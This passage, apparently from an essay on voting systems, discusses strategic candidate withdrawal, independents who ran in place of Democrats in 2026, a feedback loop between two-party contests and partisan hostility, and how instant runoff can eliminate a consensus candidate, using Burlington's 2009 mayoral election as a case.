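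Many Democrats feared that Duggan would take votes from their nominee, so the party attacked him throughout the campaign. By May this fear seemed out of date. The Jocelyn Benson campaign's *New Poll Shows Jocelyn Benson With Five Point Lead in Governor’s Race* (2026) quotes an analysis by the Chamber's pollster, Richard Czuba, who concluded that Duggan was hurting the Republican more than the Democrat by eight points. Most of the Democrats who were likely to leave Duggan had apparently already left.

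It is less clear that these Democrats were voting strategically. They began to leave when Duggan was level with Benson, so they had little reason to think he couldn't win. Some may have moved to Benson because they thought she had the better chance of beating James. Others may have become so angry with Trump that they now wanted a Democratic governor more than one who promised to work with both parties. If so, hostility had changed their first choice, and they were no longer deserting a favorite. The later stages look more like the models of strategic voting and entry, because Duggan cited the polls and money when he withdrew.

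He did not return to the race. On election night, Schuster (2026) reported in *Jocelyn Benson leads John James in Michigan governor’s race* that Benson and James were competing for the office. Three minor-party candidates were also on the ballot.

### Michael Bloomberg's decision not to run in 2016

Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City, also announced in March 2016 that he would not run for president. In a statement called "The Risk I Will Not Take", he wrote that he could win a number of states as an independent but not the 270 electoral votes needed to become president. If no candidate wins a majority of electoral votes, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. Republicans controlled Congress, so Bloomberg thought that his candidacy might well lead to the election of Donald Trump or Ted Cruz.

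Bloomberg's reasoning is close to C's, except that he feared what Congress would do as well as how the vote would split. His statement is good evidence that fear of electing a worse rival can keep a candidate out. It does not show that he was a consensus candidate, who would have to beat both Hillary Clinton and the Republican head-to-head.

### Independents in place of Democrats in 2026

The entry game has another solution, in which the established party's candidate leaves and the outsider runs. Democrats tried this in several Republican states in 2026. In the Senate races in Nebraska, Idaho and South Dakota, the Democratic nominee withdrew and left an independent as the Republican incumbent's only major opponent. Nearly 200 independents ran in more than 100 congressional races that year, according to *Win or lose, independent candidates want to meet voters in the middle* (Javaid, 2026),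 but most of them faced candidates from both major parties.

Brian Bengs, the independent in South Dakota, ran for the Senate as a Democrat in 2022 and lost by 43 points. Nichols (2026), in *Is 2026 the Year of the Independent?*, reports that voters would have a friendly conversation with Bengs, ask his party and then say they would never vote for a Democrat. An independent might win over some of these voters, but not if a Democrat is also running and most voters who oppose the Republican choose the Democrat.

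With no Democrat on the ballot, people who want the Republican to lose don't have to guess which challenger others will support, or worry that a vote for the independent is wasted or helps the Republican. When there are only two serious candidates, the best strategy is to vote for the one you prefer. The independent still has to persuade a majority to prefer him to the Republican.

None of the three did. Shinners (2026), in *When Democrats Stepped Aside, Independents Outran Them. But Only Slightly*, compared their results with those of Democrats who ran for governor in the same states on the same day, also against Republican incumbents. The figures for Nebraska and Idaho are from November 5, when officials in some places were still counting votes.

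| State | Trump's lead in 2024 | Independent for Senate | Democrat for governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 20.6 points | Dan Osborn: 43.6%, lost by 6.8 points | 42.2%, lost by 8.6 points |
| Idaho | 36.5 points | Todd Achilles: 33.5%, lost by 23.0 points | 32.3%, lost by 24.7 points |

Osborn's margin of defeat was therefore 1.8 points smaller than the Democrat's, and Achilles's was 1.7 points smaller. Bengs also lost in South Dakota, which Trump had won by 29.2 points. Shinners calls the independents' advantage over Democrats in these states modest.

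Shinners also estimated how a typical Democrat might have done by assuming that every state moved toward the Democrats as much as the country did, which early estimates put at about 15 points since 2024. By this measure, Osborn did 1.2 points worse than a typical Democrat would have, and Achilles 1.5 points worse. The comparison with governors is probably more reliable because states rarely all move by the same amount, but it still involves different candidates and a different office. Both comparisons suggest that the independent label made little difference.

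Seth Bodnar in Montana and Bill Hill in Alaska's instant-runoff House election each ran as an independent against both a Republican and a Democrat, and both lost. We can infer little from Bodnar's result about how he would have done without a Democrat in the race, because some people who preferred him to the Republican may have voted for the Democrat.

Based on Osborn's share and margin, the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, won 50.4% of the vote. Ricketts would still have won if everyone who voted for a minor candidate had voted for Osborn. Fear of splitting the vote therefore can't explain Osborn's defeat, and he was not the Condorcet winner among the people who voted.

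### When voters treat the independent as a Democrat

The Democrat's withdrawal makes the independent viable, but it may also make him look less independent. Republican voters could reasonably notice that the Democrat had left the race, that most Democrats were supporting the independent, and that his victory would cost Republicans a Senate seat. If they then see him as a Democrat under another name, their hostility to the Democratic Party will lead them to vote against him, just as they would have voted against the Democrat.

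The small gap between the independents and the Democrats running for governor fits this explanation, as does the change in Nebraska since 2024. Osborn ran for the state's other Senate seat that year, also without a Democratic opponent, and lost by about 7 points. On the same day, a Democrat lost by 25.2 points in the race for the seat that Osborn sought in 2026. In two years, Osborn's advantage over a Democrat running statewide shrank from about 18 points to less than 2. Republicans may have come to associate him with the Democratic Party.

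But the comparison has other explanations. Democrats did much better nationally in 2026, so fewer voters may have needed an independent label before they would oppose a Republican. The candidates also differed, and the Democrat who lost by 25.2 points may have been unusually weak. A survey could test the original explanation by asking Republicans which party they expected Osborn to support in the Senate, and whether they would have voted for him if they had expected him to support neither.

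If hostility did carry over to Osborn, it worked differently from the fear that makes voters desert B. B's supporters still like her best but vote for someone else because they think she can't win. A Republican who votes against Osborn because he might give Democrats control of the Senate is voting for the result she prefers, so better polls for Osborn or a promise from other voters to support him wouldn't change her mind. Strong enough hostility between the parties can therefore leave an electorate with no consensus candidate to exclude, because voters on each side come to see anyone the other side supports as an opponent.

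## How two-party contests may feed hostility between parties

Hostility between parties can help exclude a consensus candidate, but it may also be partly a result of the two-party contest that excludes her. If so, each makes the other worse, in a loop with four steps:

- Voters who dread one party become more willing to desert a favorite to stop it.
- Their desertions leave only two serious contenders.
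- Each contender, with a single rival to beat, has more to gain from attacking that rival.
- The attacks make each party's supporters more hostile to the other party, so more of them desert their favorites at the next election.

The political scientist Lee Drutman makes a similar argument in *Breaking the Two-Party Doom Loop* (2020), whose title gave the argument its best-known name. He argues that the American parties overlapped for much of the twentieth century. Liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats often voted with the other side, so Congress worked somewhat as if it had four parties. The parties then sorted into two separate camps, and control of the national government came to depend on a few close races. Each side now had more to fear from losing, and voters unhappy with both had no third party to turn to. Drutman proposes electing several representatives from each district,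 with ranked ballots, so that more than two parties could win seats.

The political scientist Till Weber (2021), in *Negative voting and party polarization*, calls the relationship between the two "a classic tragedy". In such a tragedy, each person's choice is reasonable, but together the choices leave everyone worse off. Someone who dreads Red votes for Blue even if she dislikes what Blue has become, because any other vote would help Red. Blue's leaders can then move away from the center, or campaign mainly on fear of Red, without losing her vote. Red's leaders can do the same with their own voters. If they do, both parties are more frightening at the next election, and she has even more reason to vote against Red.

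The parties face a similar trap. Suppose an attack shifts the margin between them by two points in the attacker's favor. Each party does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. The margin stays where it was, but the parties' supporters dislike each other more.

### When a loop settles down

A loop like this doesn't have to run out of control. As an illustration with invented numbers, let h be the hostility that would exist without the loop, and let g be the share of one election's hostility that the loop adds back at the next. Then

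hostility now = h + g × hostility at the last election.

If h is 20 and g is 0.5, hostility goes from 20 to 30, then 35, then 37.5, and settles at 40. In general, it settles at h/(1 − g) when g is below 1, so raising g to 0.8 would bring it to 100. If g is 1 or more, hostility grows without limit. That can't happen on a scale with a maximum, so g would eventually have to fall.

g is large only if all four steps are strong. If three steps each pass on 90% of any increase and the other passes on 10%, g is about 0.07, and the loop raises hostility by just 8%. Desertion could be a weak step, since only about four in ten British voters with a reason to desert their favorite party do so.

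### Party hostility since the 1960s

Americans' feelings about the other party have become much colder. *The rise of negative partisanship and the nationalization of U.S. elections* (Abramowitz and Webster, 2016) traces this change from 1980 to 2012 using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. On the feeling thermometer, where 50 is neutral, voters' average rating of the opposing party fell from 45 to 30 degrees, while their average rating of their own party only slipped from 72 to 70. The share who gave the opposing party 30 degrees or less rose from 27% to 56%.

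Voters also became more loyal to their parties. In 2012, 81% of party supporters voted for their own party's candidates for president, House and Senate, compared with 55% to 63% in the elections from 1972 to 1988. Feeling cold toward the other party predicted this loyalty better than feeling warm toward one's own. In the early 1980s, voters who felt cold toward the other party were about 20 percentage points more likely to be loyal than those who felt warm toward it. In 2008 and 2012, the difference was almost 40 points.

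These figures fit the idea that hostility keeps people voting for their own side. But they don't measure desertion, because a loyal voter may have liked her party's candidates best. *How negative partisanship affects voting behavior in Europe* (Mayer 2017) found that hostility also affects voting where there are many parties, across 17 countries with proportional representation.

In *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025) compared the American trend with those of 11 other countries, using surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. They treated the party a person rated highest as that person's own and averaged the person's ratings of the other parties, giving more weight to parties with more votes. The table converts the yearly trends in their supplementary tables into changes per decade on a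 scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Rating of other parties | Rating of own party |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.61 | −0.11 |
| Denmark | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| United Kingdom | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| Italy | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Spain | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| Germany | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Canada | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sweden | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Greece | −0.02 | −0.55 |
| Norway | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Netherlands | +0.08 | +0.05 |
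| Portugal | +0.32 | −0.08 |

(The figures for Italy and Spain come from ratings of party leaders. The article's text lists Portugal among the countries where ratings of other parties fell, but the supplementary table shows a rise.)

Ratings of other parties fell by a statistically significant amount in six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark, Spain and Germany. The first three are the only countries in the study that elect their main legislative chamber by plurality. On average, ratings of other parties fell by 0.35 points per decade in those three countries and by 0.06 in the other nine.

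One would expect that difference if two-party contests feed hostility, but the difference depends heavily on the United States. Denmark, which has proportional representation and many parties, had a steeper fall than Britain or Canada. The surveys also began in different years, and three countries are too few to separate the voting rule from everything else they have in common.

Ratings of parties can fall without people becoming more attached to one side. British voters cooled toward their own parties about as fast as toward the others, so the gap between the two did not grow. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva stress that citizens of most Western democracies may be no more polarized than before. But the balance of feeling has changed, and in recent elections in the United States, Britain, Canada, Greece, Italy and Spain, people disliked other parties more strongly than they liked their own.

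### Why attacks pay better against one rival

An attack can drive voters away from both its target and the attacker. Suppose the target loses 4 points and the attacker loses 2. In a two-candidate race, if everyone still votes, the voters each candidate loses go to the other, so the attacker has a net gain of 2 points. With three candidates, suppose the voters each candidate loses split evenly between the other two. The attacker then gains 2 points and loses 2, the target loses 3 overall, and the third candidate gains 3 without attacking anyone.

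Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, tested this in a real election. In 2015 they worked with Armando Lamberti, one of two main challengers to the mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. They randomly divided the town's 55 voting precincts into three groups. In 18 precincts, Lamberti's volunteers went door to door with a positive message about his plans. In another 18, they attacked the mayor over debt, waste and high taxes. They did not visit the other 19.

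The other challenger, who had nothing to do with the attack, won 3.7 percentage points more in the precincts with the negative message than in those with the positive one. In other versions of the analysis, the gain ranged from 2.7 to 4.5 points. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few precincts. Lamberti and the mayor both did slightly worse where the message was negative, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

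Strategic voting could also have produced this result. Lamberti finished a distant third, so voters his volunteers turned against the mayor may have chosen the other challenger because that candidate had a better chance of winning.

To rule this out, Galasso and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 2,971 Italians, about a mayoral race in an invented town. The candidates had similar backgrounds and no ideological differences, and participants in the three-candidate version were told that all three had similar chances of winning. Everyone watched a video advertisement from each candidate, and one challenger's video was randomly assigned to be either positive or an attack on the mayor. With three candidates, the attack raised the other challenger's share by 17.1 points, mostly by reducing the attacker's share, and had little effect on the mayor's. Participants also considered the attacker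 less cooperative and more extreme.

In the two-candidate version, attacking still hurt the attacker, though less than it did with more candidates, so the experiment does not show that attacks win votes. Attacks might work better in real party politics, where many voters already dislike the target and would welcome an attack. The invented candidates had no loyal supporters and belonged to no party that anyone hated.

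Advertising in American primaries fits the same pattern. Galasso and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, which found fewer negative advertisements in non-presidential primaries with several challengers than in two-candidate ones. This correlation may reflect other differences between crowded and two-candidate primaries. But the study examined what real candidates did, whereas the Italian experiments measured how voters responded.

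A third candidate can discourage attacks only if the voters offended by them are willing to switch to that candidate. In the 100-voter election, suppose A attacks C in a way that disgusts some of the voters who rank B first and A second. If they think B has no chance, they will probably vote for A anyway. Strategic voting could therefore remove the penalty for attacking even with B in the race. The invented election doesn't test this, because its three candidates had similar chances.

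### Do attacks make people more hostile?

The broadest evidence comes from *Deepening the rift* (Martin and Nai, 2024), which covers 17 elections in 16 countries between 2016 and 2019. It combines voter surveys with a survey of experts, who rated how negative each party's campaign was and named the rival it attacked most. For each voter who felt close to a party, Martin and Nai subtracted her rating of each other party from her rating of her own party, on scales from 0 to 10. This gave 64,844 comparisons from 15,576 people.

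The gap was larger when either party had campaigned negatively. The table shows how much larger it was for a difference of one standard deviation (the typical variation among parties) in how negatively a party campaigned. These figures adjust for the ideological distance between the two parties and other factors.

| Campaign behavior | Larger gap between the two ratings |
|---|---|
| The other party's campaign was more negative | 0.57 points |
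| The voter's own party's campaign was more negative | 0.23 points |
| The other party attacked the voter's party more | 0.45 points |
| The voter's party attacked the other party more | 0.28 points |

For comparison, a gap 0.46 points larger was associated with each additional standard deviation of ideological distance between the parties. The connection between attacks and hostility was also stronger among people who felt more attached to their party.

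Martin and Nai acknowledge that they can't test whether attacks cause hostility or hostility causes attacks. They think attacks probably cause hostility, since a party has little reason to adapt its campaign to the feelings of its rivals' supporters. But a history of conflict between two parties may explain both their attacks on each other and their supporters' mutual dislike. The experts may also have rated a campaign as more negative because they knew how bitter the rivalry was.

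Experiments avoid these problems, but their results are mixed. Martin and Nai describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers showed people either positive or negative advertisements from both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. The negative ones increased affective polarization among people who had a wide choice of media. In another experiment, Nai and Jürgen Maier had Americans read about a Republican candidate attacking a Democrat. They could not establish an overall effect on polarization, but they found an indirect effect among Democrats that depended on how negative people thought the attack was.

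In *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning*, Nai describes the evidence as converging quite strongly, which seems generous given that result. He also notes that an authoritative review found that attacks have, at best, weak effects on how candidates fare in elections. Candidates who attack may therefore be worsening hostility for little benefit to themselves. Attack advertising also hasn't simply increased along with hostility. Nai reports that more than a third of television advertisements before the 2020 presidential election contained an explicit attack, compared with well over half in some earlier elections.

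The loop also requires hostility to last from one election to the next. *Party competition and affective polarization*, a handbook chapter, cites research showing that people like their own party more and other parties less when an election is near. This finding gives some support to the idea that campaigns themselves increase hostility. But if most of the increase fades before the next campaign, g will be small.

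### Other causes of rising hostility

Nobody seems to have estimated g from election data, and the evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Surveys link hostility to strategic voting but can't show that hostility causes it. In laboratory elections, voters who want to stop a candidate often unite behind one rival when they have a poll to guide them. The Italian experiments show that a third candidate makes attacking less advantageous, but not how much this changes what politicians do. In other experiments, attacks affect hostility only under some conditions.

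The American trend doesn't show how strong the loop is either. If hostility is the number of degrees by which the opposing party's average rating falls below 50, it was 5 in 1980 and 20 in 2012. If there was no loop, the contribution of other causes must have grown from 5 degrees to 20. If the loop's strength, g, was 0.5 throughout, that contribution grew from 2.5 to 10. It could also have stayed at 4 while g rose from 0.2 to 0.8. All three explanations fit the two hostility figures exactly.

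The United States had plurality voting long before 1980, and two parties already won nearly every election. So the voting rule can't by itself explain why hostility began to rise, and voters deserting weaker candidates could hardly have reduced the number of serious contenders much further. But once hostility was rising for other reasons, strategic voting may have helped keep a third party from disrupting the two-party contest.

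Abramowitz and Webster emphasize social sorting, in which party loyalties come to line up with other divisions, especially race and religion. As the parties sorted, supporters of each came to see the other side as unlike themselves in background, beliefs and values. Partisan media then reinforced their negative feelings toward the other side. Martin and Nai mention related explanations, including that ideological disagreement has grown and that fewer issues now divide people within the same party.

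These causes fit the timing better than the voting rule does, because they changed while the rule stayed the same. They can also operate in countries with many parties. But Abramowitz and Webster don't estimate how much of the 15-degree fall each cause explains, and their account is compatible with a feedback loop. If g is 0.5, every increase in hostility from sorting or the media eventually doubles. Sorting could then be the original cause of most of the hostility, while two-party competition could account for half of its current level.

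### Would ranked ballots weaken the loop?

Advocates of ranked-choice voting often argue that it makes campaigns more civil. A candidate who insults a rival risks losing second-choice votes from that rival's supporters, and those votes may decide the election if the rival is eliminated. This would weaken the loop by giving candidates a reason not to attack.

Suppose a voter ranks Green first, Red second and Blue last, and nothing Blue does will change her first choice. Under plurality, Blue gains nothing by appealing to her. Under instant runoff, persuading her to rank Blue above Red gives Blue an extra vote if Green is eliminated and the final round is between Blue and Red. Under a Condorcet method, the same change in her ranking helps Blue in the comparison with Red even if Green is never eliminated.

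Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, used simulations to estimate how much such voters matter. Each simulated electorate had 72 voters, sorted into 24 groups of three from those who liked a given candidate least to those who liked her most. Ogren then made one group like her slightly more or slightly less and checked whether this turned a loss into a win or a win into a loss. Ogren repeated this across 250,000 elections with five candidates and sincere voters, and scaled the results so that the average voter had a value of 1.

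Under plurality, the voters most opposed to a candidate were worth almost nothing to her. They were worth 0.31 times as much as an average voter under instant runoff, and 0.64 times as much under minimax, a Condorcet method. Instant runoff therefore gives candidates some reason not to offend their strongest opponents, but these voters' ballots usually count for a candidate only when she is in the final round against someone they like even less.

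Ogren also measured how unevenly each rule spreads candidates' incentives to appeal to different voters. A score of zero means that every voter is equally worth courting. The comparison included STAR voting, in which voters score candidates from 0 to 5 and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff.

| Candidates | Plurality | Instant runoff | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.114 | 0.080 |
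| 10 | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.028 |

With more candidates, the incentives became more uneven under plurality and instant runoff but more even under STAR. Strategic voting reduced the differences between rules. The simulations leave out some benefits of courting voters, such as doing better in the polls, which matters especially under plurality.

### When loyal blocs change the incentives

Buisseret and Prato (2024), in *Politics Transformed?*, show that ranked ballots can lead a candidate to campaign more narrowly. In their model, three groups of voters each have their own candidate, and no group is a majority. Each candidate chooses between a broad platform, which everyone values somewhat, and one aimed only at her own group, which that group values more and the others not at all. Everyone votes sincerely, and voters also consider how far a candidate's group is from their own and how good a candidate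 she proves to be during the campaign.

Suppose 40% of voters are Democrats, 35% are moderate Republicans and 25% are conservative Republicans. If each group votes for its own candidate, the Democrat wins under plurality, so she may do best by concentrating on her own supporters. Under instant runoff, the conservative Republican is eliminated first, and the Democrat needs some of that candidate's supporters to rank her second. Buisseret and Prato prove that the candidate of the largest group always has a stronger incentive to campaign broadly under instant runoff than under plurality.

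The moderate Republican can have the opposite incentives. Under plurality, she loses if the Republican vote splits, so she has to appeal to conservatives as well. Under instant runoff, she can concentrate on her own 35% and wait for the conservative to be eliminated. If conservatives strongly prefer her to the Democrat, she then wins by about 60 to 40 without courting them. When the two Republican groups are close enough to each other and the conservatives are far enough from the Democrats, all three candidates campaign broadly under plurality, but the moderate Republican targets her own group under instant runoff.

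Instant runoff supports broad campaigns by every candidate if the smallest group of voters is about equally distant from the other two, because that group's second choices are then worth competing for. Strong hostility between two parties makes equal distance less likely, since voters will give their second choice to someone on their own side whatever the other party's candidate does. Ranked ballots may therefore do least to broaden campaigns where party hostility is strongest. The model doesn't include attacks, so it can't show whether candidates with broader platforms would also run more polite campaigns.

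### Evidence from American cities

Huet-Vaughn and Hou (2026), in *Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric*, studied 1,792 statements, mostly from official voter guides, that candidates for mayor or city council wrote about themselves and their cities in 277 general elections. They used a language model to classify each statement as positive or negative. They then compared changes in tone in 19 places that adopted ranked-choice voting with changes in neighboring cities that kept plurality.

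Before the change, 7.8% of statements in the adopting cities were negative. Ranked-choice voting reduced that share by an estimated 6.4 percentage points over the next three elections, with the largest fall in the first. Using a different language model, Huet-Vaughn and Hou found a reduction of 8.7 points from 10.5%. The two groups of cities had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more plausible that the voting rule caused the difference.

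This is good evidence that ranked ballots change how candidates present themselves, but weaker evidence about hostility between parties, because many American cities hold nonpartisan elections. Voter-guide statements are also milder than most campaign material, and negative statements don't always attack anyone. Some of the statements that scored highest for annoyance complained about property taxes or new development. Huet-Vaughn and Hou also left out cities that had adopted ranked-choice voting and later dropped it, where campaigns may have gone less well.

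The fall in negative language could have come from different people running instead of the same people changing their tone. Huet-Vaughn and Hou think it more likely that candidates were avoiding offense, and they found that those with negative statements received 7 to 9 percentage points less of the vote. If negativity loses votes in general, though, candidates already had a reason to avoid it under plurality.

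They also tested whether ranking candidates makes voters themselves less hostile. In an online experiment, 750 people each voted for an imaginary governor in a group of five, either by plurality or with a ranked ballot. The researchers chose the other four votes so that the participant's favorite always lost. In the ranked group, the winner was always the participant's second choice. Participants then rated their feelings about the winner on a seven-point scale. The ranked group's average was 0.026 points lower, a negligible difference, and the results rule out an improvement of more than about 0.17 points with 95% confidence. The experiment found no sign that ranking a second choice reduces hostility, though a two-minute exercise with unnamed candidates may not reproduce the effect of ranking real ones for years.

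Ogren points out that reducing negative campaigning doesn't necessarily reduce hostility between groups. A Republican who falsely accuses another Republican of corruption is campaigning negatively, but the same accusation against a Democrat is much more likely to deepen the division between the parties. Ranked ballots could eliminate many attacks within a party while doing very little to reduce hostility between the parties.

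Countries with deep ethnic divisions have tried ranked ballots for this purpose, with very different results. Ogren considers Papua New Guinea the closest to a clear success. Local polarization became much stronger after the country replaced instant runoff with plurality in 1975, and electoral violence declined after it introduced a three-choice ranked ballot in 2002. In Fiji, the outcome of the first instant-runoff election led to a coup. In the second, moderate parties won far fewer seats than their first-choice votes would suggest, and more votes transferred from moderate parties to extremist ones than the reverse.

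## How instant runoff can eliminate a consensus candidate when everyone votes sincerely

Ranked ballots remove one reason to abandon a favorite, because a voter can rank her favorite first and still have her ballot count against the candidate she fears if the favorite is eliminated. Candidate B, who lost under plurality despite being the first choice of 60 voters, would win in the first round of instant runoff if those voters ranked her first. But a consensus candidate with fewer first choices can lose under instant runoff even when everyone votes sincerely.

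Suppose 100 voters sincerely rank three new candidates, again called A, B and C.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
| 11 | B, A, C |
| 11 | B, C, A |
| 38 | C, B, A |

Head to head, B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 62 to 38, and nobody ranks her last. But she has the fewest first choices, 22, so instant runoff eliminates her first. Her ballots split evenly between A and C, and A beats C by 51 to 49.

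The other 78 voters all rank B second, but none of those second choices counts, because A and C both stay in until the end. The 38 voters who rank C first therefore get A, their last choice, even though they and B's supporters form a majority that prefers B to A.

Plurality would also elect A, with 40 votes, so changing to instant runoff doesn't help B here. It does help when similar candidates split the centrist vote. Suppose two centrists have 21 and 19 first choices, while A has 32 and C has 28. A wins under plurality. Under instant runoff, the weaker centrist is eliminated first and her votes go to the other, who then has 40. C is eliminated next, and the remaining centrist beats A by 68 to 32 if C's supporters prefer her to A. But instant runoff still eliminates the remaining centrist if the center has fewer supporters than each side.

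### The center squeeze

B's defeat is usually called a center squeeze, because rivals on both sides get the first-choice votes she would need to avoid elimination. Purple and candidate C in the 480-ballot election lose in the same way.

McCune and Wilson (2026) point out in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that when one of three candidates is a Condorcet winner, instant runoff fails to elect her exactly when she has the fewest first choices. The candidate with the fewest is eliminated first, and if the Condorcet winner survives that round, she wins the final one because she beats either opponent head-to-head.

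On a left-right line, the condition depends only on first choices. Let a, b and c be the shares of first choices for the left, center and right candidates. If every voter ranks all three and nobody ranks the center candidate last, she beats the left candidate when a is below one-half and the right candidate when c is below one-half. A center squeeze therefore happens when

b < a < 1/2 and b < c < 1/2.

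In the example, b is 22%, and the other two shares are 40% and 38%.

A Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first choices therefore wins a three-candidate race, since she can't come last in the first round. *The Australian Vote* (2025) proves that, with any number of candidates, a Condorcet winner always wins if she has more than a third of all the ballots at any stage, including transfers. She can also win with less than a third. If the left candidate has 45% of the first choices, the center candidate 30% and the right candidate 25%, the right candidate goes out first and the center candidate wins.

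The condition also allows a Condorcet winner with almost no first choices. If the first-choice shares are 49%, 2% and 49%, the center candidate beats each rival by 51 to 49. McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often accept the election of a candidate "with the fewest votes". That worry is reasonable for the candidate with 2%, whom most voters may know only as an alternative to the candidate they oppose. It is weaker for a candidate with 22% or 29%.

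Instant runoff still can't elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses head-to-head to every other candidate, because that candidate would lose the final round. McCune and Wilson also prove that if the candidates stand on a line and every voter ranks them all, the candidate ranked last by the most voters can't win. With three candidates, no one ranks the center candidate last, so the candidate with the most last places is the last choice of a majority and loses head-to-head to both of the others. In the example, 51 voters rank C last and 49 rank A last, and A wins.

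### How extreme the winner can be

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) proved a further limit on the damage from eliminating a consensus candidate in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*. They place voters and candidates on a line from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest. Suppose the voters are spread evenly along the line. If any candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the winner must come from that interval, however many others run and wherever they stand. If no candidate stands there, the one closest to the center wins.

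The proof uses the same one-third threshold:

1. Suppose eliminations leave just one candidate, x, between 1/6 and 5/6, along with some rivals outside the interval.
2. If x has rivals on both sides, x gets every voter from the midpoint with the nearest rival on the left to the midpoint with the nearest rival on the right. That stretch is half the distance between the two rivals.
3. One rival is below 1/6 and the other is above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart, and x has more than a third of the votes. (If all the rivals are on one side, x has more than half.)
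4. So x can't be last while three or more candidates remain, and x reaches the final round.
5. The other finalist is further from the center than x, so x wins.

If the candidates outside the interval go out before step 1 applies, the winner comes from inside it anyway.

Plurality offers no such protection. In one example, Tomlinson and colleagues compare how candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 do in different electorates. The table shows first choices in two of those electorates.

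| Candidate's position | Voters spread evenly | Voters crowded toward the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 27.5% | 18% |
| 0.85 | 37.5% | 42% |

The candidate at 0.85, who is outside the interval, wins both elections under plurality. Under instant runoff with evenly spread voters, the candidate at 0.3 is eliminated first, and her votes split between her two neighbors. The candidate at 0.4 then has 32.5% and the candidate at 0.2 has 30%, so the candidate at 0.2 is eliminated next. In the final round, the candidate at 0.4 beats the candidate at 0.85 by 62.5% to 37.5%.

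Tomlinson and colleagues prove that under plurality, a candidate anywhere on the line except its very ends can win if enough others crowd in on both sides. If many candidates take random positions, the plurality winner is about equally likely to come from any part of the line. Under instant runoff, a candidate in the outer sixth at either end can win only if nobody stands in the middle two-thirds. With five randomly placed candidates, the chance that the middle is empty is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%.

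But the theorem guarantees only that the winner comes from a wide interval, not that the Condorcet winner wins. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the candidates stand at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their first-choice shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. The Condorcet winner, at 0.5, is eliminated first, and the seat goes to a candidate with only a fifth of voters further out on that side. Tomlinson and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the guarantee fails for any narrower interval.

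The protection also weakens as voters move away from the center. In the second column of the table, the candidate at 0.4 would beat each of the others head-to-head, but she has at most 25% of the vote after the candidate at 0.3 is eliminated. She is eliminated next, and the candidate at 0.2 wins.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that instant runoff still has some moderating effect when a symmetric electorate is somewhat polarized, but only up to a threshold of polarization. For example, with candidates at 0, 0.5 and 1, the center candidate gets the voters between 1/4 and 3/4. If more than a third of voters are in the leftmost quarter and more than a third are in the rightmost, she gets less than a third and is eliminated first, leaving the two most extreme candidates possible. Polarization can therefore exclude a consensus candidate under instant runoff even if nobody votes strategically,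 because too few voters rank that candidate first.

In McCune and Wilson's simulations of three-candidate elections, instant runoff sometimes elected the candidate with the lowest total voter satisfaction, measured by how close each voter was to the winner. When voters ranked everyone, this happened in 0.19% of elections if they formed one central cluster on a line and 0.69% if they formed two separate clusters. When each voter had a 35% chance of ranking only a favorite, the figures rose to 1.4% and 9.8%. Most of these cases came from a center squeeze.

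All of this assumes that voters fall along one left-right line. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) studies other arrangements, including networks in which voters prefer candidates who are fewer steps away. Similar protected sets can exist there, but no known method can always check quickly whether a proposed set is protected.

### Burlington's mayoral election in 2009

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff in March 2009. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) lists 2,953 first choices for the Republican Kurt Wright, 2,586 for the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, 2,063 for the Democrat Andy Montroll and 1,306 for the independent Dan Smith. The Green candidate, James Simpson, had 35, and write-in candidates had 37.

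After Smith and the minor candidates were eliminated, 8,833 ballots still ranked at least one of the three remaining candidates. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* includes the full breakdown.

| Candidate | Next choice on those ballots | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | 1,513 Montroll; 495 Kiss; 1,289 neither | 3,297 |
| Kiss | 2,043 Montroll; 371 Wright; 568 neither | 2,982 |
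| Montroll | 1,332 Kiss; 767 Wright; 455 neither | 2,554 |

Montroll finished last and was eliminated. Kiss gained 1,332 of Montroll's ballots and Wright gained 767, so Kiss won the final round 4,314 to 4,064.

Montroll would have beaten Kiss head-to-head by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. He was also the first or second choice among the three on 69% of the ballots, compared with 54% for Kiss and 50% for Wright. He fits the definition of a consensus candidate used here well, although some of those second choices may have been grudging. With 429 more first choices at this stage, he would have overtaken Kiss and then beaten Wright.

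Wright would have won under plurality if all voters had voted for the candidate they ranked first, although he would have lost to either of the other two head-to-head. Instant runoff therefore picked the second-best of the three by majority preference, and plurality would have picked the worst. If Wright had not run, Montroll would have beaten Kiss. This made Wright a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. Advocates of ranked ballots often say that these ballots will prevent spoilers.

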